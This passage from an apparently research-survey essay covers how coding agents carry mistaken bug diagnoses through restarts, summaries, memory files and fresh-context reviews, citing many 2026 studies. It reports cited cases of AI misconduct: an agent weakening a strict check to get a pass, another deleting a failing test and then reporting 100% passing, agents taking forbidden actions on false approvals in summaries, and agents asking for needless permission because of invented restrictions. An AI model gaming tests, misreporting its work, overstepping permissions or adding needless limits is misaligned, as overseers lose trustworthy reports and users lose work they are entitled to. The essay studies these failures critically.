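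The falling yield does not show that a bad history causes the decline, because the easy exercises tend to be solved first. Suppose a model solves half the exercises with probability 0.8 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.1, and remembers nothing between attempts. It will solve 45% of the exercises at the first attempt, then 23% of those left, then 13%. The gains from restarting are better evidence, since they show that a fresh attempt was often more useful than another repair. Verma found the same with small models that could not see their failed programs. But Adnan and Kuhn did not compare their restart points with arbitrary ones, so using the formula may have been no better than restarting at an arbitrary point.

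These exercises also favour restarts, because the problem statement contains everything the model needs. An agent working on a large project may have spent thirty commands finding out how the code works, and would have to repeat that work after a restart.

### Dropping the model's own replies

A milder option is to delete only the model's messages and keep the user's. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 350 real conversations with four models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.2. They regenerated replies with different parts of the history removed and had GPT-5 compare each one with a reply based on the full history.

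Replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as keeping the full text, and so did keeping only the most recent exchange. Both used about an eighth of the context. Dropping all the model's replies reduced quality modestly, and also dropping the user's messages reduced it a lot. Little history was needed partly because 36.4% of later requests could be answered without any.

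Huang and colleagues also looked for context pollution, in which errors from a model's earlier replies carry over into later ones. A labelling model found it in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies. In one conversation, the user asked for code using a method called UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the pollution disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This is evidence against length as the cause, but the pollution was almost certain to disappear because the filler contained no mistake to carry over.

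Chat users often restate what they want or move on to something new, whereas a debugging agent may receive one request and then work alone for hours. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), published in November, shows how much this matters. It compares tasks that depend to different degrees on the model's earlier turns. The scores for GPT-5.4, including those for a method called AC3, were:

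| Task | Where the needed facts are | Full history | Replies dropped | AC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The split tasks of Laban and colleagues | The user's messages | 60.4 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Joint work on maths and programming | Partly in the model's drafts | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| Phone-company support | Results of the agent's tool calls | 68.4 | 0.0 | 57.9 |

The differences in the second row are at most three problems out of 40. The drop to zero in the third row is clearly real, since two other models also scored zero. In that test, tool results counted as part of the agent's turns, so dropping those turns erased everything the agent had looked up, and it repeated the same lookups until it ran out of steps.

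Debugging resembles the support task more than the split tasks. A harness could delete only the agent's statements and keep the commands and their results. That would be closer to the removal test, but this experiment deleted all of them.

### AC3, step by step

AC3, short for Agentic Conversation Context Curation, tries to remove the model's mistakes without losing the work it still needs. Before the model replies, a separate analyser, which can be the same model in a new context, goes through three steps:

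1. It reads only the user's messages and the system's instructions, and writes a single description of the task.
2. It reads that description together with the whole conversation, and lists what the model got right and where it went wrong.
3. It edits the context. In the version called Reset, if it found problems, it replaces the conversation with the task description, the work it judged correct and the user's latest message. If it found none, it changes nothing.

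Another version keeps the old conversation and appends the analysis, and a third has a model rewrite the conversation. The default is a conservative form of Reset that usually skips the first two user turns and acts at most three times.

The first step works only if the analyser cannot see the model's replies. When it could, the score on programming tasks fell from 53% to 11%, below the 16% that the model achieved with no analysis. Telling the analyser to rely only on what the user had said did not bring the score back to 53%. These tests used about 20 hard problems per subject, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a false account can mislead the program meant to remove it. It could also mislead a second reader who judges a diagnosis.

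Reset raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 83% to 92% on a complete set of 100 programming tasks and from 56.1% to 75.7% on 107 database tasks. Ordinary summaries, which carry over any wrong diagnosis, did not help. When a model faithfully condensed the database conversations, the score was 53.3%, and the model flagged no errors by the assistant in any of its 340 summaries.

In one published example, taken from a real debugging chat, a user could not build a Java program and kept getting the error "invalid target release: 17". The assistant had claimed that a phrase in Java's version report meant the computer could run Java programs but not compile them, but the phrase can appear either way. Without the assistant's replies, the model suggested steps the user had already tried. With the full history, it partly repeated its earlier advice. After a reset, it pointed out that the build tool might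 be using a different copy of Java from the one in the version report, which would explain why the error persisted. A judging model preferred this answer, but nobody ran the fix, and the researchers chose the example because it was favourable.

AC3 did not beat the full history in the support task with any model. It also removes far more than the errors. In one test, *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tracked 66 passages from the model's earlier replies through a reset. Only 5 survived, and every passage that had helped the model was lost. AC3's improvement therefore comes from rebuilding the task description from the user's messages, and a bug report that describes only the symptom is a poor basis for that.

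In the same study, the researchers deleted 111 passages from the models' replies, one at a time, and reran the final turn. On average, deleting a passage made almost no difference, and the effects were concentrated in a few passages. If debugging sessions are similar, removing one or two claims could be enough, provided the harness can identify them.

### Finding the turn where it went wrong

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes Loci, a method for finding false conclusions in a conversation. It treats the conversation as a series of conclusions, each of which rules out some possible answers. If the final answer is wrong, at least one conclusion must have ruled out the right answer. Loci works backwards from each remaining answer to identify which conclusions would have to be false if that answer were true.

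Suppose the shop agent has ruled out everything except a time-zone fault, and the time-zone fix then fails. The other causes on its list are the date range, the cache and the import of orders, all equally likely at the start. The agent expects each of its conclusions to be right with probability 0.9. In a simplified version of the method, a cause gets a factor of 0.9 for every conclusion it fits and 0.1 for every conclusion it contradicts:

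| Cause | Conclusions it contradicts | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date range | 1 | 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729 | 0.82 |
| Import | 2 and 4 | 0.1² × 0.9² = 0.0081 | 0.09 |
| Cache | 3 and 4 | 0.1² × 0.9² = 0.0081 | 0.09 |

The chance that a conclusion is false is the total probability of the causes it ruled out. If *b*(*x*) is the probability of cause *x*, the score of conclusion *i* is

*c*ᵢ = Σ *b*(*x*), summed over every *x* that conclusion *i* excludes.

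Here the scores are:

| Conclusion | Ruled out | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The date range covers the whole month | Date range | 0.82 |
| 2. The missing order is in the database | Import | 0.09 |
| 3. The count is still wrong with the cache off | Cache | 0.09 |
| 4. Another page, using the same cache, shows the order | Import and cache | 0.18 |

The agent should therefore go back to the date-range code. Loci deletes a conclusion if its score is very high, checks it first if the score is moderate, and keeps it if the score is low.

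Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on Twenty Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B asking the questions and sometimes misreading the answers. After a first wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8.1 more turns to reach the right one, compared with 20.2 when checking the conclusions from latest to earliest and 41.8 when restarting. When Llama chose which conclusions to check, it also needed many more turns than Loci did under the same checking rule. This fits the idea that models are bad at identifying their own errors, though Llama 3.1 8B is also a weak model.

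Restarts did much better in booking dialogues, where they took 3.2 turns compared with Loci's 2.6, and where the model could recover a lost fact by asking one question. How much work a restart adds evidently depends on how hard it is to recover the lost facts. In debugging, that can mean anything from rerunning a quick test to reproducing a rare crash.

Loci has not been tried on debugging, where its two assumptions may not hold. It assumes that the true answer is on the list from the start and that the checks are reliable. A test that runs the wrong code could let a false conclusion pass.

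### What survives in a summary

Most long coding sessions go through compaction, whether or not anyone suspects an error. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and OpenCode all have a model summarise the history when it grows too long. Only Gemini CLI checks its own summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex warns users after compaction that repeated summaries can make the model less accurate.

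A summary can state a guess as fact. "The time zone is probably wrong" may become "Cause: time zone", while the log line that prompted the guess is left out. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 prompts that agent systems use to request summaries and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps. To follow those prompts, the summariser has to interpret the session as well as record it.

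They then examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while working with simulated phone apps. A judging model looked for a source for each entry, either in the results the agent had received or in the previous summary:

| Section of the summary | Entries without a source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Work still to do | 67.7% |
| Requests the user is waiting on | 86.1% |

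These shares are upper limits, because the judge tended to miss sources. A plan can also lack a source without being false. But the entries affected what the agents did. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any earlier result, and another 3 contradicted one. In one task, a friend had asked for certain movie titles. The summary listed sending "the comma-separated movie list" as the next step, and the agent sent every title it had found.

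Only 20.5% of unsupported entries about decisions or remaining work reappeared in the next summary, but the summariser added roughly four new ones each time, so one cleanup is not enough. The method misses some entries that persist, because it counts a false claim in one summary as a source for the same claim in the next.

After every compaction, Min and Chen remove entries that have no source. With this filter, the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the tasks. In debugging, the same filter might delete a correct diagnosis that the agent reached by reasoning, because the diagnosis does not appear in any single result.

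*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested the effect of false entries in summaries by removing them. Small open-weight models worked on invented office and coding tasks until the harness replaced the history with the model's own summary. Some summaries misstated what the agent was allowed to do. In those cases, Chu restored the session to that point and let the model continue four times with the original summary and four times with neutral text in place of the false sentences.

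Forbidden actions fell from 24 to 7 of 120 runs when the summaries contained no false approvals. In one case of false approval, a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary still treated it as valid. Chu chose this comparison after seeing the data, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48.

Invented restrictions were harder to undo. In the test Chu planned in advance, the models asked for unnecessary permission in 126 of 148 runs with the false sentence and 119 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Stating the true rule, including where the model was allowed to publish, stopped most of the requests. A model may therefore repeat the same mistake after a false claim is deleted, so it also needs the correct information.

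Such false sentences were rare. Confirmed restrictions appeared in 1.2% to 2.4% of summaries on new tasks, and false approvals in at most 1.3%. These sentences concern permissions rather than diagnoses, and the tasks were synthetic, so the figures do not show how often a wrong diagnosis survives compaction in a real project. *AutoCompact* (2026) gives one example of a bad summary from a real software task, which recorded an unresolved syntax error but still contained a plan to finish without further action. Evidence can therefore survive compaction without affecting the plan.

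A better summary would keep guesses and observations apart. *FOCUS* (2026), a study of agents that search for faulty code, instructs the model to "distinguish hypotheses from observed code". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests keeping the exact observation behind an unresolved point and marking replaced claims as replaced. In the shop example, the summary could read: "Time-zone fault suspected from one late timestamp; the fix did not change the test result."

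### Memory, comments and instruction files

A false diagnosis can outlast even a full restart if the agent has written it to a file. The shop agent might save a note that March totals fail because of time zones, or comment above the new setting that it keeps orders from moving into April. It might also add a rule to AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read for project instructions at the start of each session. A new session would then begin with the diagnosis in its context, but without the failed test. The claim would also look like documentation, so the agent might question it less than its own guess or mistake it for independent support.

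Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested how agents treat wrong lines in such files. They took three outdated lines from real projects and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix 22 bugs, 732 runs in all, with each line left as it was, corrected or removed:

| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path | After correction | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
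| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents used a line when their task led them to it, and no task required the code in the last row. Correction again worked better than deletion, because some agents guessed the old folder without being told about it.

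The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, but the outdated test command sometimes falsely reassured them. It pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so no tests ran, but the way the agents had shortened the output made the computer report success. Sonnet's first check of the fix ran no tests in 19 of its 40 runs with the old command.

The agents usually found the right path within a few steps, but they told the user about the outdated line in only 21 of the 133 runs in which they had followed it. They did not correct an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. A wrong line can therefore mislead one session after another even when every session succeeds. These lines had once been true, and an agent that follows one soon finds that the folder is missing. A false diagnosis in the same file might last longer, because an agent can believe it without running into an error.

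One answer is to test a lesson before saving it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, have the agent write each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check. The agent then uses the lesson temporarily on three groups of tasks:

- 8 tasks where it should help
- 16 tasks chosen to expose a lesson that is too broad
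- 16 tasks that the agent could already solve

By default, the harness saves the lesson only if it raises the average score in the first group by at least 3 percentage points, fails on no more than 5% of the second, and lowers the average score in the third by no more than 1 point. A useful lesson that fails in some situations can be narrowed once. The harness rejects the rest.

The shop agent might propose the lesson "if an order near midnight is missing from a total, set the time zone". This lesson would fail on the original bug, where the setting changed nothing. A lesson that happened to work once would still have to pass the second group, which might include an order missing for some other reason.

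The second group matters most for catching overconfident lessons. In one set of 380 candidates, the harness rejected 101 that had helped enough in the first group to qualify. These failed on 22.8% of the tasks in the second group, compared with 1.3% for saved lessons. When Tang and colleagues removed the second group, the share of saved lessons that did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Replacing the tests with a model's judgement lowered performance.

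Most of these results come from web and app tasks with automatic checks. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each lesson has to be tested on up to 40 tasks, and a small project may not have enough suitable ones. It works best for general advice that an agent will use again. A note about the cause of one bug has no similar cases to test it on, so the agent has to check it against the bug itself.

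## Checking the diagnosis in a fresh context

In a fresh-context review, a model sees the claim or the work but not the conversation that produced it. The reviewer can be a different model or a new copy of the same one. The working agent keeps its history and what it has learned about the code, so the review avoids the main drawback of a restart. The reviewer also starts without the self-attribution bias that a model shows towards text in its own turns. But nearly all experiments on such reviews use finished code, documents or answers, not a diagnosis from a session that is still running.

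### What the reviewer receives

Suppose the harness calls a reviewer after turn 4 of the shop session, when the time-zone fix has failed and the agent has blamed a cache. A careful review would have four steps:

1. The harness copies the bug report, the original code, the agent's edits, and the commands with their full output. It leaves out the agent's reasoning, its summaries and any comments it added to the code.
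2. The reviewer, which can run its own commands, lists possible causes and a result that would rule out each one.
3. The harness then shows the reviewer the agent's claim in one neutral sentence: "A time-zone shift moves the order into April." The reviewer lists the observations that fit the claim and those that contradict it.
4. The harness sends the verdict to the working agent, along with the observation behind it: the test still returned two orders after the time zone changed.

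If the working agent writes the handover note, it can pass on its mistake. It might write: "A time-zone shift hides one March order. The fix didn't take effect, so a cache must be holding the old timestamps. Please find the cache." The reviewer looks for a cache, finds one that the shop uses for product pages, and reports it. This looks like a second opinion, but the reviewer only searched where it was told to. A better note would read: "The test expects three March orders and gets two. The missing one is timestamped 31 March, 23:30. Setting the time zone did not change the result. What could cause this?" A reviewer with that note has a reason to read the function that selects the dates.

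Two experiments suggest that the first kind of note is dangerous. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), a study of agents that look for the root cause of system failures, one tool gathered observations to support whatever cause the agent named. When that cause was wrong, the agent kept it in 83% of calls to the tool. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) reports that two models almost stopped finding design flaws in code when told that the code had already passed an automatic analysis. One of them, Llama 3.1, went from finding half of the overlong functions to finding almost none.

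The raw observations matter because they may already refute the diagnosis. *RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark of faults in robot software, audits 52 wrong diagnoses that a Claude Opus model made. In 37, the diagnosis contradicted something the model had observed, and in 46, the observations were enough to identify the true cause. A reviewer that compared the diagnosis with the observations might have caught many of these errors. But it could also have made the same mistakes, since the original model also had the observations and overlooked them.

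Even a neutral note can mislead, because the agent chose which commands to run. The better note for the shop bug still mentions a late hour and a time-zone setting, and an agent that has searched only one directory can hand over only what it found there. The reviewer therefore needs to be able to investigate for itself. *TRACE* (2026) describes such a system for finding faults in an agent's instructions and reference material. One agent names the root cause, and a second treats it as a hypothesis, searches the same sources and may confirm, refine or override it.

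### Answering without sight of the draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the idea. A model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them, and then revises the draft. For example, if the draft names Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York, the model asks where she was born and correctly answers Chicago.

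The researchers compared different ways of answering the questions. In the joint version, the model wrote the questions and answers together with the draft still in its context. In the two-step version, it answered all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, each question had its own prompt, so the answers could not influence one another either. They used Llama 65B, with these results:

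| Method | Correct share of names, people by job and birthplace | Correct share of names, Wikipedia categories | Factual score, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |

Asking the questions helped even with the draft in view, and hiding the draft helped further. Adding a separate step that compared each answer with the draft raised the score for biographies to 71.4. That comparison requires both texts, which is why the third step of the shop review reveals the claim, but only after the reviewer has formed its own view. Part of the improvement came from including fewer facts, as the average per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3.

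With the factored method, 22% of the names in the final lists were right when the model asked open questions, compared with 19% when it asked yes-or-no questions. This is a small difference on 55 test questions, but Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim stated in a yes-or-no question, whether it was right or wrong. "What could make this count too low?" is therefore probably safer to ask than "Is this a time-zone fault?"

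Chain-of-verification works when the model learned the answer in training but failed to use it in the draft. The cause of a new bug isn't in the training data, so a reviewer with no access to the code would only be guessing again.

### Cross-Context Review

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh session helps a model review its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each artifact contained five planted errors, 150 in all. The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions.

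The main score, F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a reviewer reports four problems and two of them match planted errors, its precision is 50% and its recall is 2 out of 5, or 40%, so its F1 is about 44%. A reviewer that flagged all 200 lines of a program to catch five errors would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 5%. Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged:

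| Review | What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Context-aware subagent | The original request and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

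Only the difference between the fresh review and the second same-session review is statistically significant. Its p-value is 0.004 after correcting for three comparisons, so a difference this large would rarely arise by chance if the two kinds of review were equally good. The p-value is 0.057 for the comparison with the subagent, just above the usual limit of 0.05, and 0.26 for the comparison with a single same-session review.

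In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Song claimed that the fresh review beat all three alternatives. Song withdrew the two broader claims after checking the records. The original tests used only the first of the three runs, in which the fresh review scored 37.2%. It scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two and did not come first in either. Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been real model output. All three differences would have been significant with that run included.

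The surviving result is also uncertain because the fresh reviews were in English and the same-session reviews in Korean, and the program that matched findings to errors compared them with Korean text. This could have helped or hurt the fresh reviews. The data suggest only that a model that has already reviewed its work once should probably do the second review in a new session. It would still miss a lot, since the fresh reviews found an average of 1.4 of the five planted errors.

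### Does a different model help?

A fresh session of the same model has the same gaps in knowledge. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) reused the 30 artifacts and added reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 900 review sessions under ten conditions. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 32.3%, but this was not significantly different from the 28.6% for a fresh session of the original model. Flash scored 24.0% when it also saw the original request and 27.0% when it did not, so a weaker model had no clear advantage over a fresh session of the original.

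Combining reviews from two models looked more useful. In the first run, the fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%, significantly more than the 42.7% found by two fresh Claude reviews. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain over two Claude reviews may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than a different model.

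The models also seemed to have different strengths. On code, the fresh Claude reviews scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%, while on tutorials the Claude reviews scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1%. Song did not test whether these differences were significant. A reviewer from another company can also raise false alarms because it lacks relevant information. A keyword search put 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false findings in this group, mostly claims that some feature or tool did not exist. In debugging, such a reviewer might reject a correct diagnosis because it lacks information about the library version in use.

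Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that the choice of reviewer can decide whether a review helps at all. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 the same 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer saw the problem and a draft, could not run any code, and returned a final program:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
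| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts when it reviewed them in a fresh context. When it reviewed Claude's drafts, the final programs solved 3 problems that Claude alone had failed but failed 13 that Claude alone had solved. Claude may have achieved its impressive results reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts simply by solving the problems itself, since it solved 91.4% of them without a draft. A reviewer that returns a complete solution can replace the draft without judging it. The equivalent for a diagnosis would be a reviewer that debugs the program from scratch. This is useful if the reviewer is the better debugger, but it takes almost as much work as a second session.

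### Finding an error and repairing it

A correct objection is useful only if the working agent responds to it sensibly. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked what happened each time a reviewer rejected a model's solution. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A reviewer accepted or rejected each solution, and after a rejection Flash-Lite read the criticism and revised its solution once. The reviewers were Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

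Tanveer calls the first condition self-review, but it differs from Song's same-session review. Every reviewer received only the problem and the last part of the solution, so the model was checking its own work in a fresh context. It reviewed strictly, rejecting 85% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for gpt-oss-20b, but also 35% of the correct ones, compared with 2%. Llama rejected only two answers and changed nothing.

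| What followed a rejection | Self-review (59 rejections) | gpt-oss-20b (28 rejections) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 9 (15%) | 12 (43%) |
| Wrong answer became another wrong answer | 23 (39%) | 12 (43%) |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 9 (15%) | 3 (11%) |
| Right answer became wrong | 3 (5%) | 0 |
| Right answer stayed the same | 15 (25%) | 1 (4%) |

The repair rates of 15% and 43% are based on all rejections, including rejections of correct answers. Among wrong answers alone, 9 of 41 rejections led to a repair after self-review, and 12 of 27 did after review by gpt-oss-20b. Part of that gap may be because self-review also rejected answers to harder problems, which the model was less likely to fix.

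Detecting a wrong answer did not ensure that it was corrected. The reviewer could misidentify the mistake, and the original model could ignore the criticism, or accept it and make a new error. A debugging agent could fail in the same ways. After being told that the time zone is not the cause, it might keep adjusting the time zone setting or wrongly blame the cache instead.

Ignoring criticism also helped the model keep correct answers. It changed its answer after only 3 of the 18 rejections of correct answers, and all three became wrong. If it had given up every correct answer that self-review rejected, its final score would have been below the 52 it started with. It reached 58 with self-review and 64 with gpt-oss-20b. Only the second improvement was significant, and the difference between the two could be chance. Because the experiment had one working model and 100 problems, it is better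 evidence of how reviews fail than of which reviewer to choose.

How much a rejection is worth depends on how often the agent is wrong in the first place. Let *w* be the share of wrong diagnoses, *d* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of correct ones that it rejects. The chance that a rejected diagnosis is really wrong is

*wd* / [*wd* + (1 − *w*)*f*].

If half of an agent's diagnoses are wrong, a rejection would be correct about 71% of the time at the self-review rates. If only one in ten is wrong, that falls to about 22%, so most rejected diagnoses would be correct. With the rates for gpt-oss-20b, the figure would still be about 76%, though this estimate depends on a single false rejection. A strong agent therefore needs a reviewer that rarely rejects correct diagnoses, even if it misses more errors.

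### Current models reviewing finished code

The best test with current models gives little reason to trust a bare verdict. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge finished code without knowing who had written it. Each model reviewed 2,180 implementations. Half were wrong, and each of these had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

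The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models often judge that correct code fails its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Khullar and colleagues, where GPT-5 almost perfectly separated its good patches from its bad ones in a new conversation. The difference in the code tested probably explains much of the gap. The wrong implementations in BOBA came from agents that had tested their work and declared it finished, so the obvious mistakes were mostly gone. A long-lived false diagnosis is probably closer to these implementations, because it has also survived the agent's own checks.

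Agents made better use of a verdict that was known to be right. In BOBA, an agent works through 20 requests on the same project, and hidden tests check each one. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed it one repair attempt, the models fixed between 28% and 60% of the newly failing tests. With no message, they fixed between 8% and 30% while working on the next request. A fresh start without the message did not help. For two models, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as repeating the bare rejection for three rounds. This supports sending the working agent the observation that contradicts its diagnosis as well as the verdict.

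### Coding tools and live debugging

Developers can already get a separate review in the main coding tools. Anthropic's best-practice guide for its coding agent, Claude Code, recommends a subagent that sees only the changes and the criteria for judging them. The subagent's findings go back to the working session, where the main agent can fix the problems and request another review. The guide warns that "a reviewer prompted to find gaps will usually report some", even in sound work, and advises limiting the review to problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements. Another Anthropic guide, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, suggests asking for a subagent that has not seen the earlier discussion when an unbiased analysis matters.

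Codex has a similar command, `/review`. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, it starts a dedicated reviewer that reads the selected changes and reports problems without editing any files. The reviewer uses the session's model unless the developer chooses another. Companies have also built their own versions. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes one at GA technologies in which three types of reviewer start without the main agent's conversation.

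These tools mainly review changes to code, which suits a finished fix better than an unfinished diagnosis. At turn 2 of the shop session, the agent has changed nothing, so there is nothing to review. After turn 4, the tool would review a new time-zone setting, which might look sensible. A developer can write a custom request to review the diagnosis, but would then have to decide what information to give the reviewer.

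No published experiment appears to have tested fresh-context review on diagnoses from live debugging sessions. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) comes fairly close. In that study, a model from another company reviewed 20 completed turns by coding agents, but the paper counts the reviewers' findings and does not measure whether the software improved. *DistDebug-Bench* recommends that agents gather evidence for each hypothesis separately, perhaps using a different context for each, but does not test this. It also notes that there is often no easy way to check whether a suspected piece of code is the true cause, so a reviewer of a diagnosis may have less evidence to work with than a reviewer of a finished program.

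To test this directly, researchers could copy debugging sessions at the moment the agent states a cause, including sessions where the cause is right. In some copies the agent would continue without review, in others it would review its diagnosis in the same session, and in the rest a fresh reviewer would check the diagnosis using either the agent's handover note or only the raw observations. The researchers would then count how many bugs each group fixed and how many correct diagnoses it abandoned. They would also have to give the unreviewed copies as much extra computing time as the reviews use, because an agent might find the real cause just by working longer.

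## Tying each claim to a test

A reviewer in a fresh context can also misread the evidence or accept a persuasive but wrong explanation. To rely less on any reader's judgement, the agent can write down each possible cause with a prediction that a test could disprove, run the test, and record the result with the version of the code that produced it.

In scientific debugging, programmers tie each claim about a bug to a test. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) describes an early automated version. A language model writes a hypothesis, a prediction and an experiment. Ordinary software runs the experiment, and the model uses the real output to decide whether to reject the hypothesis. The model could still explain away a result that contradicts its prediction, but this is easier to spot because the prediction is already in the text.

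### A test that separates two causes

Suppose the shop agent writes down two possible causes of the missing order. Either a time-zone shift of an hour or two moves late orders into the next day, or the date range stops at the start of 31 March. It gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The original test cannot decide between them, because both causes predict that the order from 23:30 on 31 March will go missing. The agent can add another order to the test:

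| Added order | Time-zone shift predicts | Date-range fault predicts | Separates the causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March, 23:30 | Counted in March | Counted in March | No |
| 31 March, 12:00 | Counted in March | Missing | Yes |
| Last day of February, 23:30 | Counted in March | Not counted in March | Yes |

With the noon order, the test contains four orders. The time-zone diagnosis predicts a count of three, and the function returns two. If each prediction has a 2% chance of failing for some unrelated reason, such as a typing mistake in the test, the probability of a time-zone fault falls to

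(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.212 ≈ 0.08.

Testing the order from 30 March would leave the probability at 0.8, because both causes predict the same result. An agent that already believes the time-zone fault is the cause might still count the pass as evidence for it.

The agent's record of the noon test could look like this:

- **Claim:** a time-zone shift moves late orders into April.
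- **Prediction:** the function counts three of the four orders.
- **Result that would count against the claim:** it counts two.
- **Code version:** the original code, before any edits.
- **Output:** one test run, expected 3, got 2.

Mehtiyev and colleagues found that a command that runs no tests can look like a pass, so the output should include the number of tests that ran. The agent also must not change the prediction after seeing the result. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that replaced a strict check with a weaker one to get a pass. In another case, the agent deleted a test it could not repair, then reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed.

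### Checks that would have passed anyway

Agents often run tests that reveal nothing about the bug. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, give the example of a function that formats dates wrongly for some countries. An agent edits the function, then checks that it returns a string. The check passes, but it would also have passed before the edit.

To measure how common this is, Xu and Wu had GPT-5.6 Sol work on 110 real bugs. They took the checks the agent ran after its first edit and reran them on the original buggy code and on the developers' fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the buggy code. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a fix when all its comparable passing checks also passed on the buggy code.

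Xu and Wu then tried two ways of improving the agent's checks. After a pass, some agents received a general reminder that the check might cover only part of the problem. Others learned whether the same check also passed on the buggy code:

| Outcome | No message | Reminder | Result on the buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs whose only comparable passes were uninformative | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
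| Bugs fixed | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Repeating the checks took a median of 11 seconds per run. The evidence was clearly better with the feedback than with the reminder, but the difference was less than the 10 percentage points that Xu and Wu had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The feedback did not detectably increase the number of bugs fixed. In a smaller experiment with another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the reminder seemed to help, but the extra test result had no detectable additional effect.

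A check that fails before an edit and passes afterwards shows that the edit changed something relevant, but not that the agent's explanation is right, because the check compares two versions of the code rather than two possible causes. The check can also be too closely tailored to the agent's edit. Among the checks that failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's version, 26.9% failed on the developers' fix.

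### Results from code that has since changed

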